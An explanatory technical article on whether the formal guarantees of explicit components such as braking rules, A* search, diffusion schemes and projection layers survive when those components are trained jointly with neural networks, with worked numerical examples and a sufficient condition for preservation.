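# Do hybrid neural and explicit AI systems keep their formal guarantees after joint training?

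## Neural parts, explicit parts and what a formal guarantee says

A hybrid AI system combines a neural network, which learns its behaviour from data, with a component that people have written, such as a set of logical rules, an equation, a planner or an optimisation solver. Engineers build such systems because the two parts are good at different things. A network can find a pedestrian in a camera image, a task nobody knows how to write out as rules. Engineers can read rules and equations, and sometimes prove theorems about them. Such a theorem describes the written part as it was when the theorem was proved. If engineers then connect the two parts and train them together, they have to check whether the theorem still applies to the deployed system.

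### Weights, rules and the link between them

A neural component is a function with a great many adjustable numbers in it, the weights. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, write it as $f(x;\theta)$, where $x$ is the input (the pixels of an image, say) and $\theta$ is the list of weights. Nobody picks the weights by hand. Training corrects them against examples with known answers. Suppose a network has to estimate the distance to an obstacle and outputs 38 m where a laser measured 35 m. A loss function turns the error into a single number, here perhaps the square of the difference, 9. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. The training program then moves every weight a small step the other way:

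$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ sets the step size. Over many examples, these steps lower the average loss. They are computed only to reduce the loss, so they can break a property that does not affect it.

Neuroexplicit Models, a research training group at Saarland University in Germany, defines an explicit model as one that captures knowledge about a task in a form that human experts can understand or write themselves. Logical rules qualify, as do differential equations that describe the physics of a scene. An explicit component $g(z;\phi)$ can also contain numbers $\phi$, such as a speed limit or a braking rate. Each number in $\phi$ has a meaning that people can state and check, unlike a typical neural network weight. That legibility also makes proofs practical. In *Neuroexplicit models for data processing*, a Saarland doctoral thesis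 on image processing, Schrader (2025) credits equation-based methods with "mathematical guarantees" and describes neural networks as black boxes.

To connect the parts, engineers feed the output of one into the other: $z = f(x;\theta)$, then $y = g(z;\phi)$. The quantities $z$ that pass between them form the interface, and the connected whole is a fused system. Under static integration the engineers stop there and leave both components as they were. Under joint training, which also goes by the names end-to-end training and fine-tuning, they measure the loss on the final output $y$ and work backwards with the chain rule:

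$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta}$$

The middle factor is the derivative of the explicit component, so the gradient used to correct the weights passes back through the rule or solver. The same calculation can also adjust $\phi$ if the engineers make it trainable.

### The neuroexplicit classification

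The German Research Foundation (DFG) has funded the Saarland group since 2023. "Neuroexplicit" is broader than the more common term "neurosymbolic", which covers networks combined with logic and other symbols but not, for example, networks combined with the equations of heat flow. Lee (2025), in *Introducing the Neuroexplicit Models Blog*, sorts neuroexplicit models by how the explicit knowledge is added.

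Sometimes the explicit part enters a system only through training. In Lee's example, researchers first trained a language model to carry out grammatical transformations on sentences, then tuned it for other tasks, and it did better on those that needed syntax. The finished model has no explicit part, so Lee does not credit models of this type with a formal guarantee that they will respect hard constraints.

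Other systems fuse components that already exist. In Toolformer, for example, a language model learned to call outside programs. Lee describes fusion as ranging from static integration to joint, end-to-end fine-tuning of the components.

A system can also be hybrid by design, with explicit structure built into its architecture. Lee's example is B-cos networks, which replace the usual linear step in each unit with one that multiplies the length of the input by a power of the cosine between input and weights. A cosine never exceeds one in size, so a unit's output cannot exceed the length of its input, whatever weights it learns. Lee acknowledges that the types overlap, because researchers have since converted trained ordinary networks into B-cos networks.

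Lee raises the question of guarantees in the passage on fusion, writing that integrating explicit components so as to preserve "their pre-fusion guarantees can be of key importance" in applications such as autonomous driving. Lee also writes that there are no standard frameworks or interfaces for connecting the parts, that conflicting components can interfere and make training unstable, and that researchers need to understand better how the parts interact, "especially when trained in a joint manner". The foundation's project record, *Neuroexplicit models of language, vision, and action*, likewise says that the basic design principles "are not yet well understood". Lee offers no test for whether a particular guarantee has survived fusion.

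*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) already looked forward to engineers building AI systems from components and using guarantees about the parts, and how they connect, to establish properties of the whole. Chip designers work this way. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that theories of compositional design existed for digital circuits and embedded systems but not yet for systems that mix learning and non-learning components. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, still describe typical industrial AI as modules that teams design and optimise separately, with no formal guarantees on overall behaviour. Combining parts therefore does not automatically give a system-level guarantee, even without joint training.

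### A braking rule

A car drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Half a second passes between the decision to brake and the moment the brakes bite, and from then on the car slows by at least 8 m/s². With speed $v$, delay $\rho$ and guaranteed braking $b$, the distance it needs is

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2b} = 20 \times 0.5 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 8} = 10 + 25 = 35 \text{ m}$$

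Under the braking rule, the gap to an obstacle must never fall below $d_{\text{stop}}$, the distance the car needs to stop. The controller may take any action while the gap is larger than $d_{\text{stop}}$, but must command full braking once the gap shrinks to that distance.

A short proof shows that this prevents a collision. If the command comes at 35 m, the car uses 10 m during the delay, which leaves 25 m, exactly $v^2/2b$. While the car brakes at 8 m/s², the gap and the remaining braking distance $v^2/2b$ both shrink at the rate $v$, so the difference between them stays constant. The gap therefore has not gone below zero when the car stops. Stronger braking leaves a larger gap. At exactly 35 m, braking at 8 m/s² stops the car with no gap left, so a careful designer adds a margin.

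Published versions are more general. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, derive a safe distance behind a moving car and allow for the rear car accelerating during the delay. This is the core of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. With the front car at rest and no acceleration, their formula reduces to the one above. If the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during the half second, the distance rises from 35 m to 37.8 m. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, used the theorem prover KeYmaera to check the argument for a robot driving on curves. Their model allows the robot to brake at any time but to accelerate only when the distance test passes. They proved that a robot that starts at rest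 keeps a positive distance from every stationary obstacle in every possible run of the model. The braking rate and delay are symbols in the theorem, so it holds for any values an engineer chooses, as long as the real machine brakes at least that hard and reacts within that delay.

In a fused system, the rule is the explicit component, and $\phi$ consists of the values 0.5 and 8. A network estimates the gap from camera images and passes it to the rule, so the gap is part of the interface.

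### The four parts of a guarantee

A formal guarantee is a proved statement that a property holds whenever certain listed assumptions hold. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) gives the usual notation, $E, M \models P$: in environment $E$, the system $M$ satisfies property $P$. For a system that somebody may retrain and then run on real hardware it helps to split $M$ in two, which makes four parts in all: assumptions about the inputs and surroundings, fixed parameters, exact execution, and the property proved. For an explicit component this comes to

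$$\text{for every } z \in A:\quad P\big(z,\; g(z;\phi)\big)$$

where $A$ is the set of situations that meet the assumptions, $\phi$ stays fixed, and the machine really does compute $g$.

The braking rule assumes that the obstacle stays put, that the gap given to the rule is no larger than the true gap, that the speed reading is right, that the car does not accelerate during the delay, and that the delay is no longer and the brakes no weaker than specified. On a wet road where the brakes provide only 6 m/s², a car that starts to brake at 35 m hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. The theorem remains true because it assumes stronger brakes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in RSS, where the proof fails and there might be an accident if the car in front brakes harder than the model allows.

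The parameters are the values used in the proof. If the braking parameter is 9 instead of 8, the rule triggers braking at 32.2 m, too late for a car whose brakes deliver only 8. When the guarantee concerns the network itself, the fixed parameters include its weights. Seshia and colleagues list this as a basic difficulty of verifying systems that learn. A large network is hard to model even when its training is frozen, and if learning continues, the verification has to account for the changes or be repeated as they happen.

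A formal guarantee can assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can be right about a network in ideal arithmetic and wrong about the same network as deployed. Faults can also lie in code that the proofs don't cover. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on a compression program whose core had been verified in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. An AI agent ran the program more than 105 million times on generated inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two faults outside the proofs: one in the runtime that all Lean programs depend on, and one in an unverified file-reading module. The proof checker itself can also be faulty. Openwall (2026) carried a notice of a flaw in Lean's kernel, the core that checks proofs, which had accepted a forged disproof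 of a famous conjecture. According to the notice, anyone relying on Lean proofs to certify a car under the safety standard ISO 26262 would have to recheck them with a patched kernel.

The property can be of several kinds:

- Constraint satisfaction: every output obeys a stated restriction, as when a final layer gives zero probability to any text that breaks a grammar.
- Sound inference: every conclusion follows from the premises. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, gets this from Lean.
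- Staying in a safe region: the braking rule keeps the gap positive at all times.
- Stability: a numerical scheme or a controlled machine settles down and does not blow up.
- Optimality: a solver returns the cheapest plan that meets the constraints, and no cheaper one exists.

A guarantee can also be probabilistic. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) counts a proof that bounds the chance of failure as a weaker but still quantitative guarantee.

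Work on optical flow suggests that a stability guarantee can survive joint training. In *Neuroexplicit Diffusion Models for Inpainting of Optical Flow Fields*, Fischer, Peter and colleagues (2024) reconstruct the motion in a video frame from a few known points. A diffusion equation spreads the known values, and a network, trained end to end, chooses the equation's settings for each image. One setting, $\alpha$, must lie between 0 and ½ for the scheme to be stable. The network's raw output $z_0$ can be any number, so they set $\alpha = \sigma(z_0)/2$, where $\sigma$ maps every number into the range from 0 to 1. This keeps $\alpha$ in range whatever weights the network learns. They also tie a second setting to $\alpha$ by formula and choose the time steps to keep the scheme stable.

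### Why a good test score is something else

Tests measure how often a system succeeds on a sample. Usman, Gopinath and Sun (2021) describe the standard procedure for neural networks, which is to train on labelled examples and then measure accuracy on labelled examples held out of training. A score of 99.9 per cent is evidence about inputs like those in the held-out set, but it does not rule out a failure on the next input.

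A guarantee covers only the property it states. A car that never moves satisfies the braking theorem, which is why Mitsch and colleagues also prove that their robot can reach its goal. A guarantee that rests on a badly chosen assumption can be less useful in practice than a good test. Mitsch and colleagues note that testing can reveal bugs but cannot rule them out, and that a proof can rule them out in the model but cannot show that the model is realistic.

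Testing alone is an impractical way to show that a car's fatal accidents are rare enough. Suppose a car causes a fatal accident with probability $p$ in any hour of driving, and engineers test it for $1/p$ hours. The chance that the test produces no fatal accident is $(1-p)^{1/p}$. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that this is at least $e^{-2}$, or 13.5 per cent, and for small $p$ it is close to 37 per cent. An unsafe car would thus pass more than a third of the time. For their target of one fatality in a billion hours, they estimate that the test would take 30 billion miles of driving. They add that the test has to start again if a single line of the planning software changes.

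## When a guarantee survives joint training

The proof of the braking rule does not refer to the weights of any neural network. It holds for every car that meets its assumptions, so retraining a network in the car affects the guarantee only if it makes one of those assumptions false. The same reasoning applies to other explicit components and gives engineers a condition they can check before training starts.

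### The condition and its proof

Write the fused system as

$$y = E\big(f(x;\theta),\, s;\, \phi\big)$$

Here $E$ is the explicit component, with parameters $\phi$, and $z = f(x;\theta)$ is the network's output, as before. The letter $s$ collects the other inputs to $E$, such as a speed reading, and any facts about the surroundings that the property refers to. A property $P(s,y)$ then holds for every choice of weights if:

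1. somebody has proved $P(s, E(z,s;\phi))$ for every $z$ that $f$ can output under any weights, every $s$ in a set $S$ and every $\phi$ in a range $R$;
2. $s$ belongs to $S$ whenever the system runs;
3. training keeps $\phi$ inside $R$;
4. the computer executes $E$ exactly;
5. nothing changes $y$ after $E$ has produced it.

To prove this, take any weights $\theta$ and any input $x$. Then $z = f(x;\theta)$ is a possible output of $f$, $s$ lies in $S$ and $\phi$ lies in $R$, so $P(s, E(z,s;\phi))$ holds. The computer executes $E$ exactly and nothing alters the result, so the system delivers $E(z,s;\phi)$. Because the weights were arbitrary, the property holds before training and after every gradient step, whatever the loss. For a system that acts many times a second, $z$, $s$ and $y$ stand for whole sequences of values. If training continues while the system runs, the proof must also allow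 $\phi$ to change during the run.

A variant of the braking car meets the condition. Suppose a laser measures the gap $d$ and the network only decides how hard to brake, from not at all to fully:

$$E(z,s;\phi) = \begin{cases}\text{full braking} & \text{if } d \le v\rho + v^2/2b\\ z & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A network with random weights may brake at odd moments or not at all. The car still stops in time, because the proof allows any amount of braking while the gap is long enough.

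The guarantee applies to the system with $E$ in it. Some researchers use shielded training, in which a controller is trained with a safety mechanism, or shield, in the loop. As *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out, the controller alone does not inherit the guarantee, so the shield has to stay in place after training. In *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions* (2026), gradients pass through a safety filter that remains part of the deployed controller, and the safety constraints hold during and after training.

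Many proofs do need something from the network. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, divide such a proof into three lemmas. One shows that the whole program is safe with any function that meets a stated requirement. Another translates the requirement into the scaled numbers that the network works with, and the last shows that the trained network satisfies it. In their example, a car follows a road 6 units wide in a crosswind, with a position sensor that can be off by 0.25. They proved in Agda, a theorem prover, that the car never leaves the road if the wind speed shifts by at most 1 per time step and the controller's output $c$ satisfies

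$$|c + 2p - q| < 1.25$$

whenever the current reading $p$ and the previous reading $q$ are within 3.25 of the centre. Retraining invalidates only the lemma about the trained network, since the other two hold for any weights.

Engineers can sometimes avoid that lemma by building the requirement into the architecture. Here they could set $c = q - 2p + 1.2\tanh(r)$, where $r$ is the network's raw output. The function $\tanh$ never exceeds 1 in size, so the inequality holds whatever the network learns, and the general condition applies with $r$ in the role of $z$. A factor of 1.25 would be too large, because the inequality is strict and a computer rounds $\tanh$ of a large number to exactly 1.

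### How the braking rule fails

Suppose the engineers make the assumed braking rate $b$ trainable, and training moves it from 8 to 10 m/s². At 20 m/s the rule now computes a stopping distance of $10 + 400/20 = 30$ m and accepts a 30 m gap as long enough. The real brakes still deliver 8 m/s². After the half-second delay the car has 20 m left and needs 25, so it reaches the obstacle at

$$\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \times 8 \times 20} = \sqrt{80} \approx 8.9 \text{ m/s}$$

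A loss that rewards short journeys pushes $b$ upward. The derivative of the stopping distance with respect to $b$ is $-v^2/2b^2$, so near $b = 8$ each extra 1 m/s² lets the car brake about 3 m later. If the training data contain no near-collisions, no term in such a loss opposes this increase.

Engineers can prevent this by making the dangerous values unreachable. The proof covers any assumed braking rate $b$ up to the 8 m/s² that the brakes actually deliver, so they can set $b = 8\sigma(r)$, where $r$ is the trainable number and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. Training could still push $b$ towards zero, which would keep the car safe but make it brake for obstacles kilometres away.

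Control engineers have faced the same choice with model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly solves an optimisation problem to plan a few steps ahead, then carries out the first step. *Optimization of the Model Predictive Control Meta-Parameters Through Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a method that tunes such a controller by trial and error, with no explicit mechanism to keep the planning problem solvable or the machine stable. Zanon and Gros had already restricted the tuning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC* (2019). Their controller plans against a set of possible next states, and they allow a parameter update only if that set still contains every transition recorded so far. If the set also contains every transition that can occur, the controller respects its constraints at all future times. They acknowledge that no finite amount of data can establish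 this condition without further assumptions. In the braking car, the equivalent rule would cap $b$ at the weakest braking measured so far, but braking might be weaker still on a wetter road.

In the original car, where the network estimates the gap, the proof also fails if the estimate is too high. If it is 5 m too high, the rule receives 35 m when the obstacle is 30 m away, and the car again hits the obstacle at 8.9 m/s. Restricting the output to a fixed range does not help, because the largest safe estimate depends on the true gap, which the system does not know. Joint training can make such errors systematic by changing what the network's output represents.

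The other parts of the condition can also fail, with or without training. The table gives one example for each part, all with a true speed of 20 m/s and a required distance of 35 m.

| What goes wrong | Gap when the rule commands braking | Speed at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Training raises the assumed braking rate to 10 m/s² | 30 m | 8.9 m/s |
| The network overestimates the gap by 5 m | 30 m | 8.9 m/s |
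| The speedometer reads 18 m/s | 29.3 m | 9.6 m/s |
| The program checks the gap only every 0.2 s | as little as 31 m | up to 8 m/s |
| A later component removes a quarter of the braking | 35 m | 10 m/s |

### Corrections and blends

The last row of the table is an example of a bypass, a path by which learned numbers reach the output without going through $E$. Engineers build bypasses because a provably safe controller is often clumsy, and a network that adds a small correction to its commands can make the ride smoother. But the proof applies only to the command before the correction.

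A bounded correction can be safe if the engineers allow for it. Suppose the network can change the braking by at most 1 m/s² either way, which a $\tanh$ output enforces for all weights. The car then brakes at 7 m/s² or more, so the rule has to use $b = 7$, which raises the required distance from 35 m to 38.6 m. In general, if the property is a limit $y \le y_{\max}$ and the correction can be as large as $\varepsilon$, $E$ must enforce $y \le y_{\max} - \varepsilon$. Without a bound on the correction, no finite margin is enough. A correction that can only add braking needs no margin, since harder braking leaves a larger gap.

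The margin can be large. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) derives one for controllers that use a learned function to tell safe actions from unsafe ones. If the learning error is at most $\varepsilon$, tightening the constraint by $2\beta\varepsilon/(1-\beta)$ ensures that the system meets the original constraint, where $\beta$ is a constant below one. At $\beta = 0.9$ the margin is $18\varepsilon$, and the error bound $\varepsilon$ must still be established separately.

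Blending has the same problem. Let $y = (1-\lambda)\,y_{\text{safe}} + \lambda z$, where $z$ is the network's command. If $y_{\text{safe}}$ is 8 m/s² of braking, $z$ is no braking and $\lambda$ is ¼, the car loses a quarter of its braking, as in the last row of the table. Capping $\lambda$ at ⅛ limits the loss to 1 m/s², and the 38.6 m rule holds again. Even a blend of two safe commands can be unsafe. For example, a car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but the average of the two paths runs into it.

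*Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (Cao, Borrelli and Joa, 2025) adds a neural network's output to a certified backup controller and checks the result at every training step. The network's final layer starts at zero, so the sum initially equals the backup controller and its proof applies. After an ordinary gradient step, the two would differ and the proof would no longer apply. The method therefore tests candidate weight changes in simulation, estimates which are safe, and moves the weights to the closest safe point. If the new weights fail the test, it makes the estimate more cautious and tries again. By induction, all the intermediate controllers are safe if the first one is safe and the check succeeds at every step.

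In one of their experiments, a network had to fit a curve that exceeds a limit of 1.4 in places. With the check, the fitted curve flattened out at the limit. When they replaced the check with a penalty in the loss, the fitted curve did not stay strictly within the limit. In another, the task was to bring a moving point to rest, and the network learned to imitate a deliberately harmful expert. Its behaviour became more like the expert's, but it could still bring the point to rest from the starting states that the backup controller could handle.

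The induction is only as reliable as the check. The limit of 1.4 applies to every input from −3 to 3, but Cao and colleagues test it at 64 points. For controllers, they use a chosen set of dangerous scenarios instead of verifying exhaustively. Their claim is therefore weaker than the general condition, which requires no test of the weights.

### Keeping one guarantee and losing another

Training may preserve only some of a component's guarantees. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) gives an example of a robot approaching a wall. The safety score of a state is a known term, such as the distance to the wall, minus a learned allowance for braking. The output layer forces the allowance to be zero or more, so a state inside the wall never counts as safe, however bad the network is. A state in front of the wall can still wrongly count as safe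 if the network underestimates the braking distance. *Safety-Aware Performance Boosting for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2026) describes neural controllers whose design keeps a stable machine stable for any weights but typically does not enforce hard limits on quantities such as position or motor force.

A* search, the standard algorithm for finding lowest-cost routes, shows the split most clearly. It keeps a list of places it has reached but not yet explored. For each one, it adds the cost of the best route so far to a heuristic $h$, which estimates the remaining cost, then explores the place with the lowest total. If it finds a lower-cost route to a place it has already explored, it puts that place back on the list. Suppose a neural network supplies $h$, the graph is finite and every step has a positive cost.

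A* still finds a route if one exists, whatever finite numbers the network outputs as its heuristic, because the heuristic affects only the order in which A* explores places. A* returns a place to its list of places to explore only when it finds a shorter route there. Only finitely many routes are shorter than the first one it found, so each place returns finitely often and the search must end. If a route to the goal exists, the search cannot end with an empty list, because exploring the start adds the next place on that route, exploring that place adds the one after it, and so on until A* selects the goal.

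Proving that the route is the shortest also requires an admissible heuristic, meaning one that never overestimates the remaining distance. Suppose a direct road to the goal is 5 km long and a route through a village is 4 km, with the village halfway. If the network estimates 10 km from the village to the goal, the village's total is 2 + 10 = 12 km, while the goal's total by the direct road is 5 km. A* therefore selects the goal and returns the longer route. An estimate of 2.9 km would still be too high, but the village's total would be 4.9 km and A* would find the shorter route.

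Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025), in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\**, prove a bound that fits this example. The extra cost of the route is at most the largest overestimate along the cheapest route:

$$C_h - C^* \le \max_{v}\,\big[h(v) - h^*(v)\big]$$

Here $C_h$ is the cost of the route found, $C^*$ is the lowest possible cost, $h^*(v)$ is the true remaining cost from place $v$, and $v$ ranges over the places on the cheapest route. If the heuristic overestimates by at most 0.9 km, A* cannot return a route 1 km longer than the shortest one.

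The bound suggests a design whose guarantee survives training. Let $h_0$ be a known estimate that never exceeds the true cost, such as the straight-line distance, and let the heuristic be $h_0 + \varepsilon\sigma(r)$, where the network outputs $r$. The route then costs at most $\varepsilon$ more than the cheapest one, whatever the network's weights. Taking the smaller of $h_0$ and the network's estimate would restore exact optimality, but the network could then never raise the estimate above $h_0$, and a better admissible heuristic reduces search by raising the estimate.

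As Futuhi and Sturtevant note, learned heuristics typically overestimate in places, and recent methods often give up the guarantee of finding a shortest path. Their method uses a loss that penalises overestimates, which reduced them to around one state in a million on simplified versions of the Rubik's Cube. For the version that keeps only the eight corner pieces, the network reproduced the table of distances perfectly. A computer can check all of that table's roughly 88 million entries, but the full cube has about $4.3 \times 10^{19}$ states, too many to check this way. *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (2026) adjusts heuristics until they underestimate on validation data. This is evidence of admissibility (never overestimating) on similar states, but it does not restore the proof that the search finds a shortest path.

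### Diffusion with learned settings

Diffusion smooths a row of numbers, as heat evens out along a metal rod. With a grid spacing of 1, an explicit scheme computes each new value $u_i'$ directly from the old ones:

$$u_i' = u_i + \tau\big[g_+(u_{i+1}-u_i) - g_-(u_i-u_{i-1})\big]$$

Here $\tau$ is the time step, and the diffusivities $g_+$ and $g_-$ control how much flows between a point and its right and left neighbours. Let a network choose every diffusivity. Collecting terms gives

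$$u_i' = \tau g_-\,u_{i-1} + \big(1-\tau g_- -\tau g_+\big)\,u_i + \tau g_+\,u_{i+1}$$

The three coefficients add up to 1. If every diffusivity lies between 0 and 1 and $\tau$ is at most ½, no coefficient is negative, so the new value is a weighted average of old ones and stays between their minimum and maximum. A sigmoid output keeps each diffusivity between 0 and 1 whatever the network's weights are. The general condition therefore holds, and the values stay bounded while the network learns where to smooth.

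With $\tau = ½$ and a diffusivity of 3 everywhere, the coefficients are 1.5, −2 and 1.5. A single 1 in a row of zeros becomes −2 after one step, 8.5 after two and −35 after three. *Translating Diffusion, Wavelets, and Regularisation into Residual Networks* (Alt, Weickert and Peter, 2020) gives the general limit on this grid, $\tau \le 1/(2g_{\max})$, so a diffusivity of 3 requires a time step of at most ⅙. The paper also shows that one such step has the form of a block in a residual network, a common type of deep network. A network made only of these blocks is stable at any depth.

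Fischer and colleagues, whose system fills in the motion between known points of a video frame, rely on a related but weaker guarantee. Their scheme comes from Weickert, Welk and Wickert's *L2-Stable Nonstandard Finite Differences for Anisotropic Diffusion* (2013), and they prove no new stability theorem for it. The 2013 paper studies diffusion that can be stronger in one direction than another on a two-dimensional grid. Two settings, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, determine how the scheme combines neighbouring pixels. Weickert and colleagues proved that the energy behind the scheme is never negative, for any allowed directional pattern, exactly when $|\beta| \le 1-2\alpha$. Under this condition, and with a small enough time step, the sum of the squared pixel values never grows.

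A bound on the sum of squares does not keep each value between the old minimum and maximum. If the row 1, 1, 0, 0 becomes 1.1, 0.6, 0.4, −0.1, the sum of squares falls from 2 to 1.74, but two values are now outside the original range of 0 to 1. On the 3 × 3 pixel neighbourhood that the scheme uses, a minimum–maximum guarantee is possible only if diffusion in the strongest direction is at most 5.82 times that in the weakest. The network of Fischer and colleagues sets both strengths freely between 0 and 1, so it can exceed that ratio. When the task is to fill in missing pixels, the unknown pixels start at zero and have to grow, so the theorem instead guarantees that the difference between two runs with the same known pixels does not grow.

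For this weaker property, the architecture satisfies the general condition. Besides the built-in limit on $\alpha$, it keeps the diffusion strengths between 0 and 1, and its formula for $\beta$ picks the edge of the allowed range. Schrader, Weickert and Krause (2023), in *Anisotropic Diffusion Stencils*, later derived explicit time-step limits for this family of schemes. With $\beta$ set in this way, their formula reduces to

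$$\tau \le \frac{1}{2\lambda_1 + 2(1-2\alpha)\lambda_2}$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the stronger and weaker diffusion strengths. The denominator is never more than 4, so a time step of ¼ is safe for the basic scheme whatever the network outputs. Fischer and colleagues speed the scheme up by extrapolating between steps, and choose the extrapolation weights, too, to keep it stable.

They also tried letting the network learn $\beta$ independently of $\alpha$, which removes the stability guarantee. The average error fell at every density of known points, but by at most 0.04 pixels. Gradient descent on the error alone would therefore favour the version without the guarantee. They judged the gain insignificant and recommended against learning $\beta$.

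## Layers that force the output into an allowed set

The optical-flow network uses a sigmoid to keep its settings in range, which works because engineers know the range in advance. Other requirements link several outputs, as when two motors share one battery, or change over time, as when a shrinking gap changes the braking required. A projection layer placed after the network can handle both kinds by converting the network's output into one that meets the requirements. This explicit component satisfies the general condition because its property holds for every input the network could send it, so training cannot break the guarantee by changing the weights.

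### The nearest allowed output

Let $C(x)$ be the feasible set, which contains every output that satisfies all the constraints in situation $x$. The network computes a raw output $u = f(x;\theta)$, and the layer returns the member of $C(x)$ closest to it:

$$y = \arg\min_{z \in C(x)} \|z - u\|^2$$

Suppose a network chooses a car's throttle setting, from 0 to 1, and the limit near a school is 0.3. If the raw output is 0.9, the layer returns 0.3. A raw output of 0.2 is already allowed, so the layer returns it unchanged.

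With many outputs, finding the nearest allowed point is an optimisation problem. If every constraint limits a weighted sum of the outputs, it is a quadratic programme, which fast solvers can handle. In 2017 Brandon Amos and Zico Kolter turned such a solver into a network layer, OptNet, and sent gradients back through it. Min, Sonar and Azizan (2024) explain in *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Universal Approximation Guarantees* that researchers first used these layers to let networks learn optimisation processes. But to enforce known constraints, they freeze the layer. The guarantee depends on this, because a layer whose limit drifts from 0.3 to 0.5 during training will enforce 0.5.

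Most of these layers also need $C(x)$ to be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two allowed outputs stays inside the set. Limits on speed or motor force define convex sets, but the set of paths around an obstacle isn't convex, as the earlier blend of a left-hand and a right-hand path showed.

### Sending gradients back through a solver

Joint training needs the derivative of $y$ with respect to $u$, but a solver is a loop, and differentiating every pass through the loop takes a lot of memory. The implicit function theorem avoids this by using equations that hold at the solution, however the solver got there. For the throttle they are

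$$y - u + \lambda = 0, \qquad \lambda\,(y - 0.3) = 0,$$

together with $y \le 0.3$ and $\lambda \ge 0$. The number $\lambda$ measures how hard the limit pushes back. At $u = 0.9$ the solution is $y = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 0.6$.

If $u$ changes by a small amount $du$, both equations must still hold, so

$$dy - du + d\lambda = 0, \qquad (y - 0.3)\,d\lambda + \lambda\,dy = 0.$$

At $u = 0.9$ the second equation becomes $0.6\,dy = 0$, so $dy = 0$ and the derivative is 0. At $u = 0.2$, where $\lambda = 0$ and $y - 0.3 = -0.1$, the same equation gives $d\lambda = 0$, so $dy = du$ and the derivative is 1. In a larger problem these equations become a linear system, which the training program solves during the backward pass.

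This zero derivative can stall training. Suppose the right throttle setting was 0.2. The layer returned 0.3, so the squared error is 0.01 and its derivative with respect to $y$ is 0.2. Multiplying that by the layer's derivative of 0 gives a gradient of 0, so the network gets no correction from this example even though its output was wrong. If the network also controls the steering, the steering output still gets its gradient, because the layer blocks only changes that push across an active limit.

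At exactly $u = 0.3$, both $\lambda$ and $y - 0.3$ are zero, and the second equation reads $0 = 0$. The derivative is 1 just below this point and 0 just above it, so the theorem gives no answer. Yang, Gu and Yuan (2026), in *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks*, object that OptNet-style methods rely on assumptions that exclude such points and that can easily fail in practice. For linear constraints they use a substitute, the HS-Jacobian, that exists everywhere. Let $H$ contain one row for each equality constraint and one for each inequality whose limit the projected output has reached. Then

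$$J = I - H^\top (HH^\top)^{\dagger} H,$$

where $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse, which exists even if $HH^\top$ has no inverse. Multiplying a gradient by $J$ keeps the part that runs along the active constraints and removes the part that runs across them. At a throttle of 0.3, $H = 1$ and $J = 0$.

Yang and colleagues prove that the HS-Jacobian is a conservative mapping, a generalised derivative that obeys the chain rule at almost every point along any path. Backpropagation can therefore combine it with the derivatives of the other layers. They use this to prove convergence guarantees for Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent, when it trains networks with linear constraints. These guarantees concern training, while the constraints hold whichever gradient the program uses, even a wrong one. Convergence also does not fix the stalled throttle, because $J$ is 0 at $u = 0.9$ too.

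### HardNet: a formula in place of a solver

For linear constraints, Min and colleagues often need no solver. Their layer, HardNet, enforces a single constraint $a^\top y \le b$ with

$$y = u - \frac{a}{\|a\|^2}\,\max(0,\; a^\top u - b).$$

For the throttle this is $0.9 - \max(0, 0.6) = 0.3$. With several constraints $Ay \le b$ the formula becomes

$$y = u - A^{+}\max(0,\; Au - b), \qquad A^{+} = A^\top (AA^\top)^{-1}.$$

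Multiplying by $A$ shows that this works. Since $AA^{+} = I$, the result is $Ay = Au - \max(0, Au - b)$, and each entry is the smaller of the raw value and its limit. The inverse exists only if the constraints are independent, so there can be no more constraints than outputs. A later version of the layer counts a lower and an upper limit on the same quantity as one constraint. The method handles equalities separately by solving them for some of the outputs and applying the formula to the rest.

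With more than one constraint, HardNet does not always return the nearest allowed output. For example, a car might have two motors, where the front motor may use at most 0.3 of the available power and the two together at most 1. If the network outputs 0.9 for the front and 0 for the rear, the nearest allowed output is 0.3 and 0. But HardNet doesn't change a constrained quantity that is already within its limit. The total of 0.9 is within its limit, so HardNet keeps it and returns 0.3 for the front and 0.6 for the rear. Both answers obey the limits, but HardNet's turns on the rear motor, which the network had set to 0.

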